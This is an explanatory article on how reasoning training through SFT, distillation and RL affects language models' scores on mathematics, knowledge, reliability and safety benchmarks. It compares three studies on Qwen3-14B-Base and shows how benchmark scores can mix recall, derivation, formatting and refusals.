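# Does Reasoning Training Improve Factual Recall, Reliability and Safety? How Benchmarks Can Tell the Gains Apart

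## What reasoning training changes, and why one score cannot show it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first adjust its billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which stores many facts in its weights but has not been trained to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or work through a problem before answering. Later training adds those habits. One part of it, reasoning training, teaches the model to write out steps before it answers, mostly on mathematics, code and logic problems, where a program can check the result.

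Models trained to reason score far higher on mathematics. Their scores on tests of factual knowledge, truthfulness and safety often rise or fall too, even when the training didn't cover those areas. These changes are hard to interpret because the model may be deriving answers better, recalling more of the facts it already stores, writing its answers in a form that suits the grader, or refusing more or less often than before.

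### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

The simplest way to train a model to reason is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect worked solutions and adjust the model's weights to make each token of a solution more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. People can write the solutions, but often a stronger model does, in which case the training is called distillation. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had Qwen3-32B solve mathematics problems, discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base on the rest.

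Distillation can teach a student model facts, tone and refusals as well as a method of working, if the training samples include text unrelated to reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models with about 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that about 200,000 of those were unrelated to reasoning and covered writing, translation and factual questions.

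In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts, and the checker needs only the right final answer. DeepSeek's version starts by sampling a group of answers to one question, 16 in one of the company's runs. A program compares each final answer with the reference and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (For code, it runs the submission against test cases.) Each answer then gets an advantage:

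advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the four right answers and lowers it for the other twelve. Training also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Thousands of such steps raised the score of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone, from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

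If RL can reward only answers that the model already sometimes produces, it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability R, the chance of at least one correct answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − R)^k. When R is 1%, that chance is 1% with one sample and nearly 100% with 1,024.

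Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@1,024. Suppose a model solves one test question 30% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, and 90% and 0% of the time afterward. Its pass@1 on the two questions rises from 15.5% to 45%, while its pass@1,024 falls from practically 100% to 50%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern more often than any other, especially on mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a puzzle task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, where RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

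They also compared solution strategies on 240 questions. The RL-trained model used fewer strategies per question than its base model (2.66 against 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This suggests a new ability but falls well short of showing one, because a strategy that the base model picks 2% of the time will be missing from 16 samples about 70% of the time.

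Commercial models rarely come from a single training step. DeepSeek built R1 with a small round of SFT, then RL on reasoning, then SFT on the 800,000 samples, then more RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model, measures the combined effect of all these steps. Controlled studies instead use a matched baseline, which is the same model before the one training step under study, tested in the same way. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses such baselines for SFT, RL and distillation separately, comparing each reasoning model with its instruction-tuned predecessor.

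### Reasoning, knowledge, safety and reliability

Reasoning tests measure the ability to derive an answer from the information given. Competition mathematics comes closest to testing this ability alone, because each problem states nearly everything the solver needs except standard methods.

Knowing a fact involves both encoding and recall. A fact is encoded if the weights store it, and the usual evidence is that the model can complete the fact in a context like the one it learned from. Recall is producing a stored fact in reply to a question, without documents or search. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap with the rock band Oasis. A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there. They deliberately set a lower bar for encoding than for knowledge.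 A fact counts as encoded if the model gets more than half of its gradable answers right on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage. It counts as known only if the model passes that mark on each of four questions, which cover two wordings and both directions. They test encoding without written reasoning steps, so that the model cannot work the fact out instead. Plain accuracy does not distinguish facts the model never stored from those it stored but cannot recall.

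Safe behaviour means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so measuring it takes two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. A grader also has to judge refusal separately from harm, because a harmless response can be either an answer or a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An explanation and a needless refusal are both harmless, so scanning responses for harmful content would not distinguish them.

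Reliability combines accuracy with abstention and calibration. Abstention is declining to answer because the model doesn't know the answer or none exists. Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two OpenAI models had nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA, with GPT-4o-mini answering 8.6% of the questions correctly and o1-mini 8.1%. But GPT-4o-mini attempted almost every question and got 90.5% wrong, whereas o1-mini left 28.5% unanswered and got 63.4% wrong. A score can reflect this difference by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model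 breaks even only when 90% of its attempts are right.

Reliability depends on all three capabilities. An accurate model needs stored facts, and it may need some inference to notice that a question has no answer. Its safety behavior also matters, because SimpleQA puts safety refusals and an honest "I don't know" in the same category. R1 scored 63.7% on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, against 68.0% for V3. DeepSeek-AI attributes the lower score mainly to refusals after safety training, and says R1's accuracy without that training is over 70%. A lower score on a knowledge test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge. The Korean version, *KoSimpleQA* (2025), excludes refusals from its calibration figure by using only attempted questions.

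### The tests that recur

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of mathematics problems |
| AIME | Problems from the yearly American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on general encyclopaedic knowledge |
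| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer |
| IFEval | Instructions that demand a particular output format |
| HaluEval | Texts in which the model has to recognise fabricated content |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts paired with responses, with human labels for harm and refusal, built to test moderation tools |

GPQA-Diamond causes the most confusion. Its makers wanted questions that a web search would not solve. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored only 34% on the full set of 448 questions, after more than half an hour each with web access. The Diamond subset keeps questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders did not. DeepSeek-AI lists it under knowledge in one place and among reasoning-related benchmarks in another, while Huan and colleagues list it under reasoning.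 Both labels are defensible because the questions tend to need both stored facts and a derivation.

### Five ways to miss one question

Here is an invented question of that kind. A sample starts as one gram of pure polonium-210. How many watts of heat does it give off after 277 days: 36, 72, 144 or 288? The solver needs the half-life of polonium-210, about 138 days, and the energy of each decay, about 5.4 million electronvolts. With the number of atoms in a gram, these give about 144 watts at the start. After 277 days, about two half-lives, a quarter of the polonium remains, so the answer is 36 watts.

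A model can miss this in at least five ways:

1. Its weights do not store the half-life, and it makes one up.
2. Its weights store the half-life, and it would complete an encyclopaedia sentence correctly, but it fails to produce the figure in reply to this question.
3. It recalls both facts and misuses them, for instance by halving the heat once instead of twice, and picks 72.
4. It works out 36 watts but hits the length limit before naming an option, or names the option where the grading program does not look.
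5. It refuses, because polonium-210 is a notorious poison and the question resembles a dangerous one.

An accuracy score counts each of these as the same zero.

### What a rise from 40% to 50% can mean

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 such questions right before reasoning training and misses 12 in each of the five ways. After training, it gets 50 right. The gain could come from ten more derivations carried through correctly, ten more recalled facts, ten more answers that finish inside the length limit, or ten fewer refusals. SFT on solutions rich in science could also have supplied ten missing facts. The total can also hide forgetting. If the model now gets 25 questions right that it used to miss, and misses 15 that it used to get right, the total is still 50.

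A model that left 40 questions unanswered and now picks one of the four options at random gains ten right answers on average, without improving in any way a user would care about. Guessing also makes the score overstate how many questions the model can solve. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores s + (1 − s)/4 on average, so a score of 40% can correspond to 20% solved and a score of 50% to 33%.

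Some of the rise may be luck. If each run answers each of the 198 questions once and the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so a ten-point gain is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 answers per GPQA question and averaged their scores, which removes much of the noise of relying on a single answer.

R1's published results are a real example of this problem. Compared with V3, R1 gained 12.4 points on GPQA-Diamond (59.1% to 71.5%) and 5.2 on SimpleQA (24.9% to 30.1%), but lost 2.8 on IFEval (86.1% to 83.3%). The much smaller gain on SimpleQA, where there is little to derive, makes it doubtful that R1 learned a great deal of science, though the two tests differ in too many ways to prove that it didn't. A reader who saw only the GPQA-Diamond gain, reported as a gain in knowledge, might conclude that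 it did.

A well-chosen test can rule out some explanations for a gain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a mathematical task and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model already wrote its answers in the expected form and scored 83%. RL raised the score to 88% under the same prompt, while SFT alone gave 82%. Neither better formatting nor better recall explains the gain well, since the base model's format was already right and grade-school problems need few facts.

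### The effect of training and the effect of thinking

A reasoning model has different weights from its predecessor. It also usually writes steps before it answers, which the predecessor may not do. To find the effect of training, researchers have to compare the model before and after with thinking in the same state. To find the effect of thinking, they run one and the same model with thinking on and thinking off. Calderon and colleagues made the second comparison on 13 models. Where a model had a thinking setting, they turned it down to zero for the "off" condition. For GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 they got the "on" condition by prompting the model to write out steps. A model can therefore think without dedicated reasoning training, and a full comparison has four cells. The figures here are invented:

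| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40% | 47% |
| After reasoning training | 42% | 50% |

A study that tested the old model with thinking off and the new model with thinking on would report a gain of ten points. Training accounts for only two of those points when measured with thinking off, or three when measured with thinking on, and thinking accounts for the rest.

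A low score with thinking turned off is weak evidence that training damaged the model's abilities. A model that has practised answering only after written steps may do badly without them simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

Many published comparisons run along the diagonal of such a table, so the models differ in both training and thinking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-preview, which thinks before answering, scored 42.7%, while GPT-4o, which does not, scored 38.2%. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking alone can help a model recall facts it already stores, so the 4.5-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that training added knowledge.

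## Transfer from mathematics training to other tests

Competition mathematics problems contain almost no facts about chemistry or medicine. If a model trains only on such problems and then scores higher on GPQA-Diamond, it can't have learned the missing science from them. Three research groups have run this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's base model with 14 billion weights. All three found large changes outside mathematics, but they disagree about which kind of training transfers and, in places, about whether a score goes up or down.

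### An audit and a controlled comparison

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 reasoning models that others had trained and released with open weights. They used twelve tests in three groups. The mathematics group contained MATH500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME. The "other reasoning" group contained GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HEAD-QA (exam questions for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group contained CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval and HaluEval.

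To compare models that started at different levels, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on one test is the score after training minus the score before, divided by the score before. Averaging these gains within a group gives the group's gain, and then

index for a group = 100 × (the group's average relative gain) / (the average relative gain on mathematics)

If mathematics scores improved, an index of 50 means the other tests improved half as much in relative terms, and a negative index means they got worse. For example, one of the group's own RL models had average relative gains of 176% on the mathematics tests and 52% on the non-reasoning tests, so its non-reasoning index is 52/176, or about 29. Most of the non-reasoning gain came from CoQA alone.

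The paper tabulates the index for 15 of the models, nine trained with SFT and six with RL. On the non-reasoning tests, the index was negative for all nine SFT models, ranging from −3 to −166, and positive for five of the six RL models. On the other reasoning tests, it was positive for eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models.

The SFT and RL models had different starting points, which may explain part of RL's apparent advantage. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, and all six RL models started from base models. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions in the expected way and can only lose that habit, while a base model can gain many points just by learning it. The audit contains one fair comparison, between two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same 232,000 questions, which went beyond mathematics. The non-reasoning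 index was −57 for SFT and +39 for RL.

In the controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues removed the difference in starting points by training the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems in separate SFT and RL runs. The SFT run made one and a half passes through solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. The RL run trained on the problems for 140 steps.

SFT raised the mathematics average from 27.7% to 49.8%, and RL raised it to 53.8%. The two methods also had similar results on GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 42.6% to 55.9% with SFT and 57.7% with RL. On LiveCodeBench, SFT lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%. HEAD-QA showed the same pattern with smaller changes, from 37.6% to 34.8% with SFT and 40.2% with RL. The gap between the methods was largest on the non-reasoning tests, where the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT and rose to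 53.2% with RL.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. As a model reads a question, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next layer. The researchers reduced these lists to their two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics questions, the RL model moved 8.5 units and the SFT model 19.2. But on the non-reasoning tests, where their scores differ most, the two models moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), so drift measured this way doesn't explain why SFT did so much worse on those tests.

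Token probabilities separate the methods better. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 between the base model and the RL model, and 0.283 between the base model and an SFT model trained on solutions without the thinking part. One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. The base model would have ranked 14 tokens differently in the RL model's response, and 158 in the response of the SFT model trained with thinking. These counts exaggerate the contrast if the SFT response was longer. However, many of the 158 tokens were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which shows that the SFT model had carried the deliberation it learned from mathematics over to writing an email.

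This difference arises partly because RL mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, while SFT teaches phrasing that the model would rarely have used.

### The same problems on a second model

Cheng and colleagues reused this mathematics data, with about 48,000 problems for RL and 40,000 solutions for SFT, to train two models: Qwen3-14B-Base again, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions. They ran RL for 200 steps and added a Qwen run with 5,000 coding problems mixed in. Besides the tests above, they used ToolUse, in which the model must write a precisely formatted call to an outside program.

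| Test | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% | 56.1% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 52.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 30.8% |

After RL on the same problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Some of the changes are too small to mean much, as on HEAD-QA, but others are large. On ToolUse, Qwen's score fell by 8 points and Gemma's rose by 9. On MC-TACO, Qwen's rose by 13.5 points and Gemma's fell by 8.4.

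Gemma had little gain to transfer because its mathematics scores barely improved. RL raised its MATH500 score by only 2 points and its AIME 2024 score by 2.5, compared with 12 and 19 points for Qwen. The two models also differ in family, in pretraining and in whether they had already learned to follow instructions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, ran standard RL on mathematics on four models with between 1.4 and 4 billion weights. Each model's average mathematics score rose by less than 4 points, and its average on four tests outside mathematics changed by less than 1 point. Their own RL method raised the average outside mathematics by 6 to 7 points on two models that run the same layers several times before writing each token. However, those models started with GPQA scores of 12% and 19%, below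 the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses never reached an answer within the short output limits. The new method also shortened responses to the mathematics problems it trained on, so part of the gain may come from more responses reaching an answer within those limits.

In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, SFT did worse than RL on most of the outside tests. It lowered Gemma's score on all 14 and Qwen's on 10. But the Qwen SFT model beat the RL model by almost 9 points on GPQA-Diamond, and still led by 6 when the RL data included code. On AIME 2024 it scored 63.0%, against 33.1% for the RL model. Even for Gemma, SFT gave slightly better AIME scores than RL did.

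The HEAD-QA row helps separate knowledge from reasoning. Cheng and colleagues scored this test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, so the model writes no steps. Neither kind of training changed Qwen's score by as much as one point. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model writes out its reasoning, RL added 5 points and SFT almost 14. One would expect these results if mathematics training didn't change what the model knows but changed how it uses that knowledge when it writes out its reasoning. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

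A model's ToolUse score can drop even when it still writes correct tool calls. In one case, the Qwen model wrote the correct call both before and after RL, but after RL it went on to invent the tool's reply and repeat the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

The gains outside mathematics were also harder to forecast. The researchers fitted curves to the first 200 steps of the two Qwen RL runs, then continued both runs to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but the coding and planning scores less reliably.

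### What longer training does

The SFT models described so far were trained for one and a half passes, or epochs, over their solutions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that this was too little training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, each containing a long thinking part followed by a clean write-up. After one epoch, the AIME 2024 score had risen from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the GPQA-Diamond score had risen by less than 3 points and the IFEval score had fallen by 10. They continued training to eight epochs and tested the model along the way. One epoch is 80 steps, and the figures after step 0 are averages of three runs.

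| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 40.8% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Tokens per GPQA response | 1,000 | 23,300 | 19,200 | 17,000 | 14,100 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Scores fall sharply within the first 20 steps, then recover and end well above where they started. IFEval scores follow the same path more slowly and pass their starting level only at around step 320. A researcher who stopped training early would conclude that SFT on mathematics lowers scores on other tests.

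Response length helps to explain the dip. By step 20 the model had learned to write very long responses like its teacher's, but not yet how to use the length to solve problems. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an intractable equation, noted several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens without answering. At step 640 it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it. Responses averaged 23,300 tokens at the bottom of the dip, and the limit was 32,768, so many probably ended before reaching an answer, and the dip would then partly reflect unfinished responses rather than lost ability.

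The pattern held when Ren and colleagues changed the teacher to DeepSeek-R1, replaced mathematics with code, or kept the learning rate constant. It was also clear in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base. Too much training caused broad damage only when they combined sixteen epochs with a doubled, constant learning rate. For the same number and size of updates, repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

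Early stopping explains only some of the disagreement with the other two studies. It is consistent with the GPQA-Diamond scores. In the longer run by Ren and colleagues, the model scored 51.7% after seeing 41,000 solutions, counting repeats (step 160), and 60.0% after 82,000 (step 320). The SFT model of Cheng and colleagues scored 56.1%, between those two, after 60,000. Early stopping doesn't explain the LiveCodeBench scores. At the same two steps, the longer run scored 48% and 53%, far above its base model, while the SFT models in the other two studies had dropped to around 20%. Something else in the training or testing must have differed, and none of the three papers identifies it.

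### What the worked solutions teach

If the training problems contain no science, the useful part may be the thinking that accompanies them. Ren and colleagues tested this with four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The main set had full solutions, including both the thinking and the final write-up. The second kept only the write-ups. The third paired the same problems with human-written solutions of mixed quality, often with steps missing. The fourth replaced competition mathematics with thinking traces from Countdown, a game in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target.

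| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 61.8% |
| Solutions with thinking | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Same solutions without thinking | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 59.0% |
| Countdown with thinking | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 65.4% |

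(One of the paper's tables puts the untrained model's GPQA-Diamond score at 44.1%, which would shrink the gains in that column by about two points.)

Removing the thinking part from the training examples removed nearly all of the AIME gain and most of the GPQA gain. It also made each example much shorter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the thinking's content from the effect of having less text to learn from. But the IFEval score was somewhat higher after training without thinking (71.7%) than with it (68.9%). Training on the human-written solutions gave lower scores than no training on all four tests in the table, so a study that used such data could easily blame SFT for a decline caused by the data.

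The Countdown row is the most informative about knowledge. The game requires a player to try combinations and back up when one fails. Its traces contain no physics, chemistry or biology, yet training on them raised GPQA-Diamond by 9 to 11 points. The model must therefore already have been able to recall or derive more of the science than its earlier score showed. We can't tell from the experiment whether it now reasons better from facts it could always recall or recalls more of them because it writes for longer. MMLU-Pro rose by less, under 4 points, so the benefit varies a good deal between tests that rely on knowledge.

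Weaker models gained much less from the same traces. Training on Countdown raised the GPQA-Diamond score of Qwen3-8B-Base by about 2 points. It barely changed the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which has more parameters than Qwen3-14B-Base but started with much lower scores. Ren and colleagues infer that a model needs enough background knowledge before it can benefit from a general habit of searching and checking.

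They found a similar pattern when they gave the full solutions to Qwen3 models of four sizes. The model with 14 billion weights made broad gains. The ones with 8 and 4 billion also recovered from the dip, but gained less. Qwen3-8B-Base, for instance, finished only 2 points above its starting score on LiveCodeBench, though its AIME score quadrupled. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, ended slightly worse than it began on mathematics and LiveCodeBench. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%, though its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Its GPQA responses still averaged 28,000 tokens at the end of training. In one response to a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check them, until it reached the length limit.

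The researchers compared the probabilities that the largest and smallest trained models gave to each token of 11 long solutions from the training set, to see what the small model had not learned. The large model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of plan. The small model could predict much of the calculation but was poor at predicting when the solver would reconsider.

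### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Much of this work responds to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. That paper compared the two methods on arithmetic and navigation tasks and, as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, found that RL coped better with new written rules and new visual variants. Ren and colleagues note that the SFT examples in Chu and colleagues' paper contained no long thinking traces. They also ran their own comparison, using the same problems and number of updates for both methods. With this comparison included, all three studies report scores for both methods on Qwen3-14B-Base.

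| Study | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Before | 13.0% | 42.6% | 29.7% |
| | SFT | 52.0% | 55.9% | 21.9% |
| | RL | 55.7% | 57.7% | 40.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Before | 14.3% | 42.4% | 29.4% |
| | SFT | 63.0% | 56.1% | 18.8% |
| | RL | 33.1% | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | Before | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% |
| | SFT, eight epochs | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
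| | RL | 19.7% | 51.2% | 44.0% |

"SFT memorizes" is wrong as a general statement. In all three studies, a model trained to imitate solutions to mathematics problems improved on graduate-level science questions. It gained far more than the RL model in two of them and trailed by less than 2 points in the third, which is within the noise for a test of 198 questions. The Countdown result is even harder to describe as memorisation.

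The claim that "RL generalizes" is better supported, at least for Qwen. RL raised Qwen's scores on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench in all three studies, while SFT improved code scores less consistently. But RL slightly lowered Gemma's GPQA-Diamond score and did not change its LiveCodeBench score.

The RL results also vary widely. AIME 2024 scores after RL ranged from 20% to 56%, although all three groups used the same base model and the same family of algorithm. Cheng and colleagues trained on nearly the same problems as Huan and colleagues, and for more steps, but got a much smaller gain. Ren and colleagues warn that their RL run is sensitive to the design of the reward, and that matching the number of updates did not match the total computation. Given this variation, comparing one RL run with one SFT run can't establish which method is better.

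The comparison is also uneven because the SFT model learns from the solutions of Qwen3-32B, a larger model that could already reason at length. It is not surprising, then, that a few epochs of SFT can beat a few hundred steps of RL without a teacher on AIME. A teacher's solutions can also supply facts the model never stored, such as a half-life, which RL on mathematics cannot do.

The slogan holds up only as a claim that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, RL lowered 6 of Qwen's 14 scores on outside tests, and SFT lowered 10. For Gemma the counts were 10 and 14, and SFT's losses were usually much larger. Even this difference may depend on how long the training lasts. After eight epochs of SFT, the model trained by Ren and colleagues scored higher than it had before training on all seven of their outside tests of reasoning and general ability, though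 it complied with more harmful requests. Those seven tests did not include ToolUse or CoQA, where SFT caused some of its largest losses in the other studies.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma deteriorated so much under SFT because its teacher came from the Qwen family and worked in ways unfamiliar to Gemma. A result from Ren and colleagues is evidence that this is not the full explanation. When they trained Gemma3-27B-Base on solutions by the same teacher, its scores rose on every test, with GPQA-Diamond going from 8.2% to 50.3%. That model was larger and trained for longer, and it was a base model whose scores were already too low to fall much. The Gemma that deteriorated had already learned to follow instructions. Starting from an instruction-tuned model may therefore matter as much as the match between teacher and student, but nobody has yet varied the two separately.

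### A theory of shifting strategies

To explain why one kind of training helps some tasks and hurts others, Cheng and colleagues treat solving a problem as two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as setting up an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. Its chance of success is the sum, over all strategies that work for the problem, of

(chance of picking the strategy) × (chance of carrying it out correctly)

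When RL rewards a correct answer, it makes the strategy behind that answer more likely on the training problem. Because the same weights govern the choice on every problem, some of the new preference carries over to others. How much depends on feature overlap. The model represents each problem as a vector of features, and the overlap c between a new problem and a training problem is

c = (dot product of the two vectors) / (squared length of the training problem's vector)

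The overlap is 1 if the two problems have the same features, 0 if they have nothing in common, and it can be negative. The theory then gives the probability of each strategy on the new problem:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability on the training problem after training / before training)^c

If training multiplies the odds of one strategy against another by some factor on the training problem, it multiplies them by that factor to the power c on the new one, where c is the overlap. The change in log odds is therefore proportional to the overlap. With many training problems, each contributes a factor of this kind.

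Suppose a model is trained on a problem that can be solved with an equation but not by trying cases. Before training, it uses each strategy half the time. Afterwards it uses the equation 90% of the time, so the odds in favour of the equation rise from 1:1 to 9:1. Now take a new problem that can only be solved by trying cases, with an overlap of 0.5. Before training, the model used the equation on this problem 40% of the time and tried cases 60% of the time, which is odds of 2:3. Training multiplies these odds by 9^0.5, or 3, making them 2:1, so the model now tries cases only a third of the time. If it carries out that strategy correctly 90% of the time both before and after training, its accuracy falls from 54% to 30%. If the new problem had needed the equation instead, the same shift would have raised the chance of picking the right strategy from 40% to 67%.

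More training shifts the odds further. In the limit, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from the training set, with each training problem weighted by its overlap with the new one. These strategies keep their original proportions relative to one another. If none of them solves the new problem, accuracy on it falls to zero.

The theory also gives a reason why SFT would forget more. If writing an equation and searching through cases both solve a training problem, RL rewards both, and in the limit their relative probabilities stay the same. SFT raises the probability of only the strategy the teacher demonstrated and drives that of the other towards zero. The effect on new tasks depends on how well the demonstrated strategies suit them, so SFT can still do better than RL, as it did on GPQA-Diamond.

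The proofs need strong assumptions:

- All tasks draw on one finite library of strategies.
- Training changes the preferences but not the features through which the model represents problems.
- The features of different training problems are independent of one another, and the model can learn to answer every training problem correctly.
- Practice at carrying out strategies on the training problems doesn't change how well the model carries them out on the new one.
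- RL includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the limiting results hold as that penalty shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

Real training changes features, and practice at algebra presumably helps with algebra elsewhere. According to the theory, without the penalty the model collapses onto whichever working strategies it favoured at the start. Huan and colleagues switched this penalty off in their RL run, so the theory's explanation of why RL preserves old habits doesn't strictly apply to the experiment that showed the effect most clearly.

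Cheng and colleagues also did not measure the overlap between their training problems and the outside tests, or work out which strategies each test requires. The theory can therefore explain a rise or a fall on any test after the fact, but it did not predict that ToolUse scores would fall for Qwen and rise for Gemma. The paper's comparison of written solutions indirectly supports the theory. On one programming problem, the base model's 16 responses used three methods, and all 16 responses after RL used the same one of those methods.

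### New abilities or reweighted ones

Earlier studies disagreed on whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL models fell behind their base models when both had many attempts, while Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL for long enough solved a wider range of problems.

After RL on mathematics, pass@1 and pass@1,024 sometimes moved in opposite directions. On AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@1 doubled from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its pass@1,024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, Qwen's pass@1 also doubled, but its pass@1,024 rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Gemma's pass@1,024 on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. On the puzzle task BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1 dropped from 9.1% to 7.3%, while its pass@1,024 nearly doubled from 16% to 30%.

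The AIME figures are weaker evidence than they look because each year has only 30 questions, and a change of 6.7 points is just two of them. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one of the two lost questions three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the RL model solved neither. On AIME 2025, the RL model solved one of its two new questions 24 times and the other once. A single lucky response therefore decided whether some questions counted as solved, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that neither year's change is statistically significant.

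GPQA-Diamond is unsuitable for this purpose because a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per question, the Qwen base model therefore reaches 100%, while the RL model reaches 97.5%. The RL model never gets the remaining five questions right because it has settled firmly on wrong answers, so the gap reflects a loss of variety and doesn't measure how much science either model knows.

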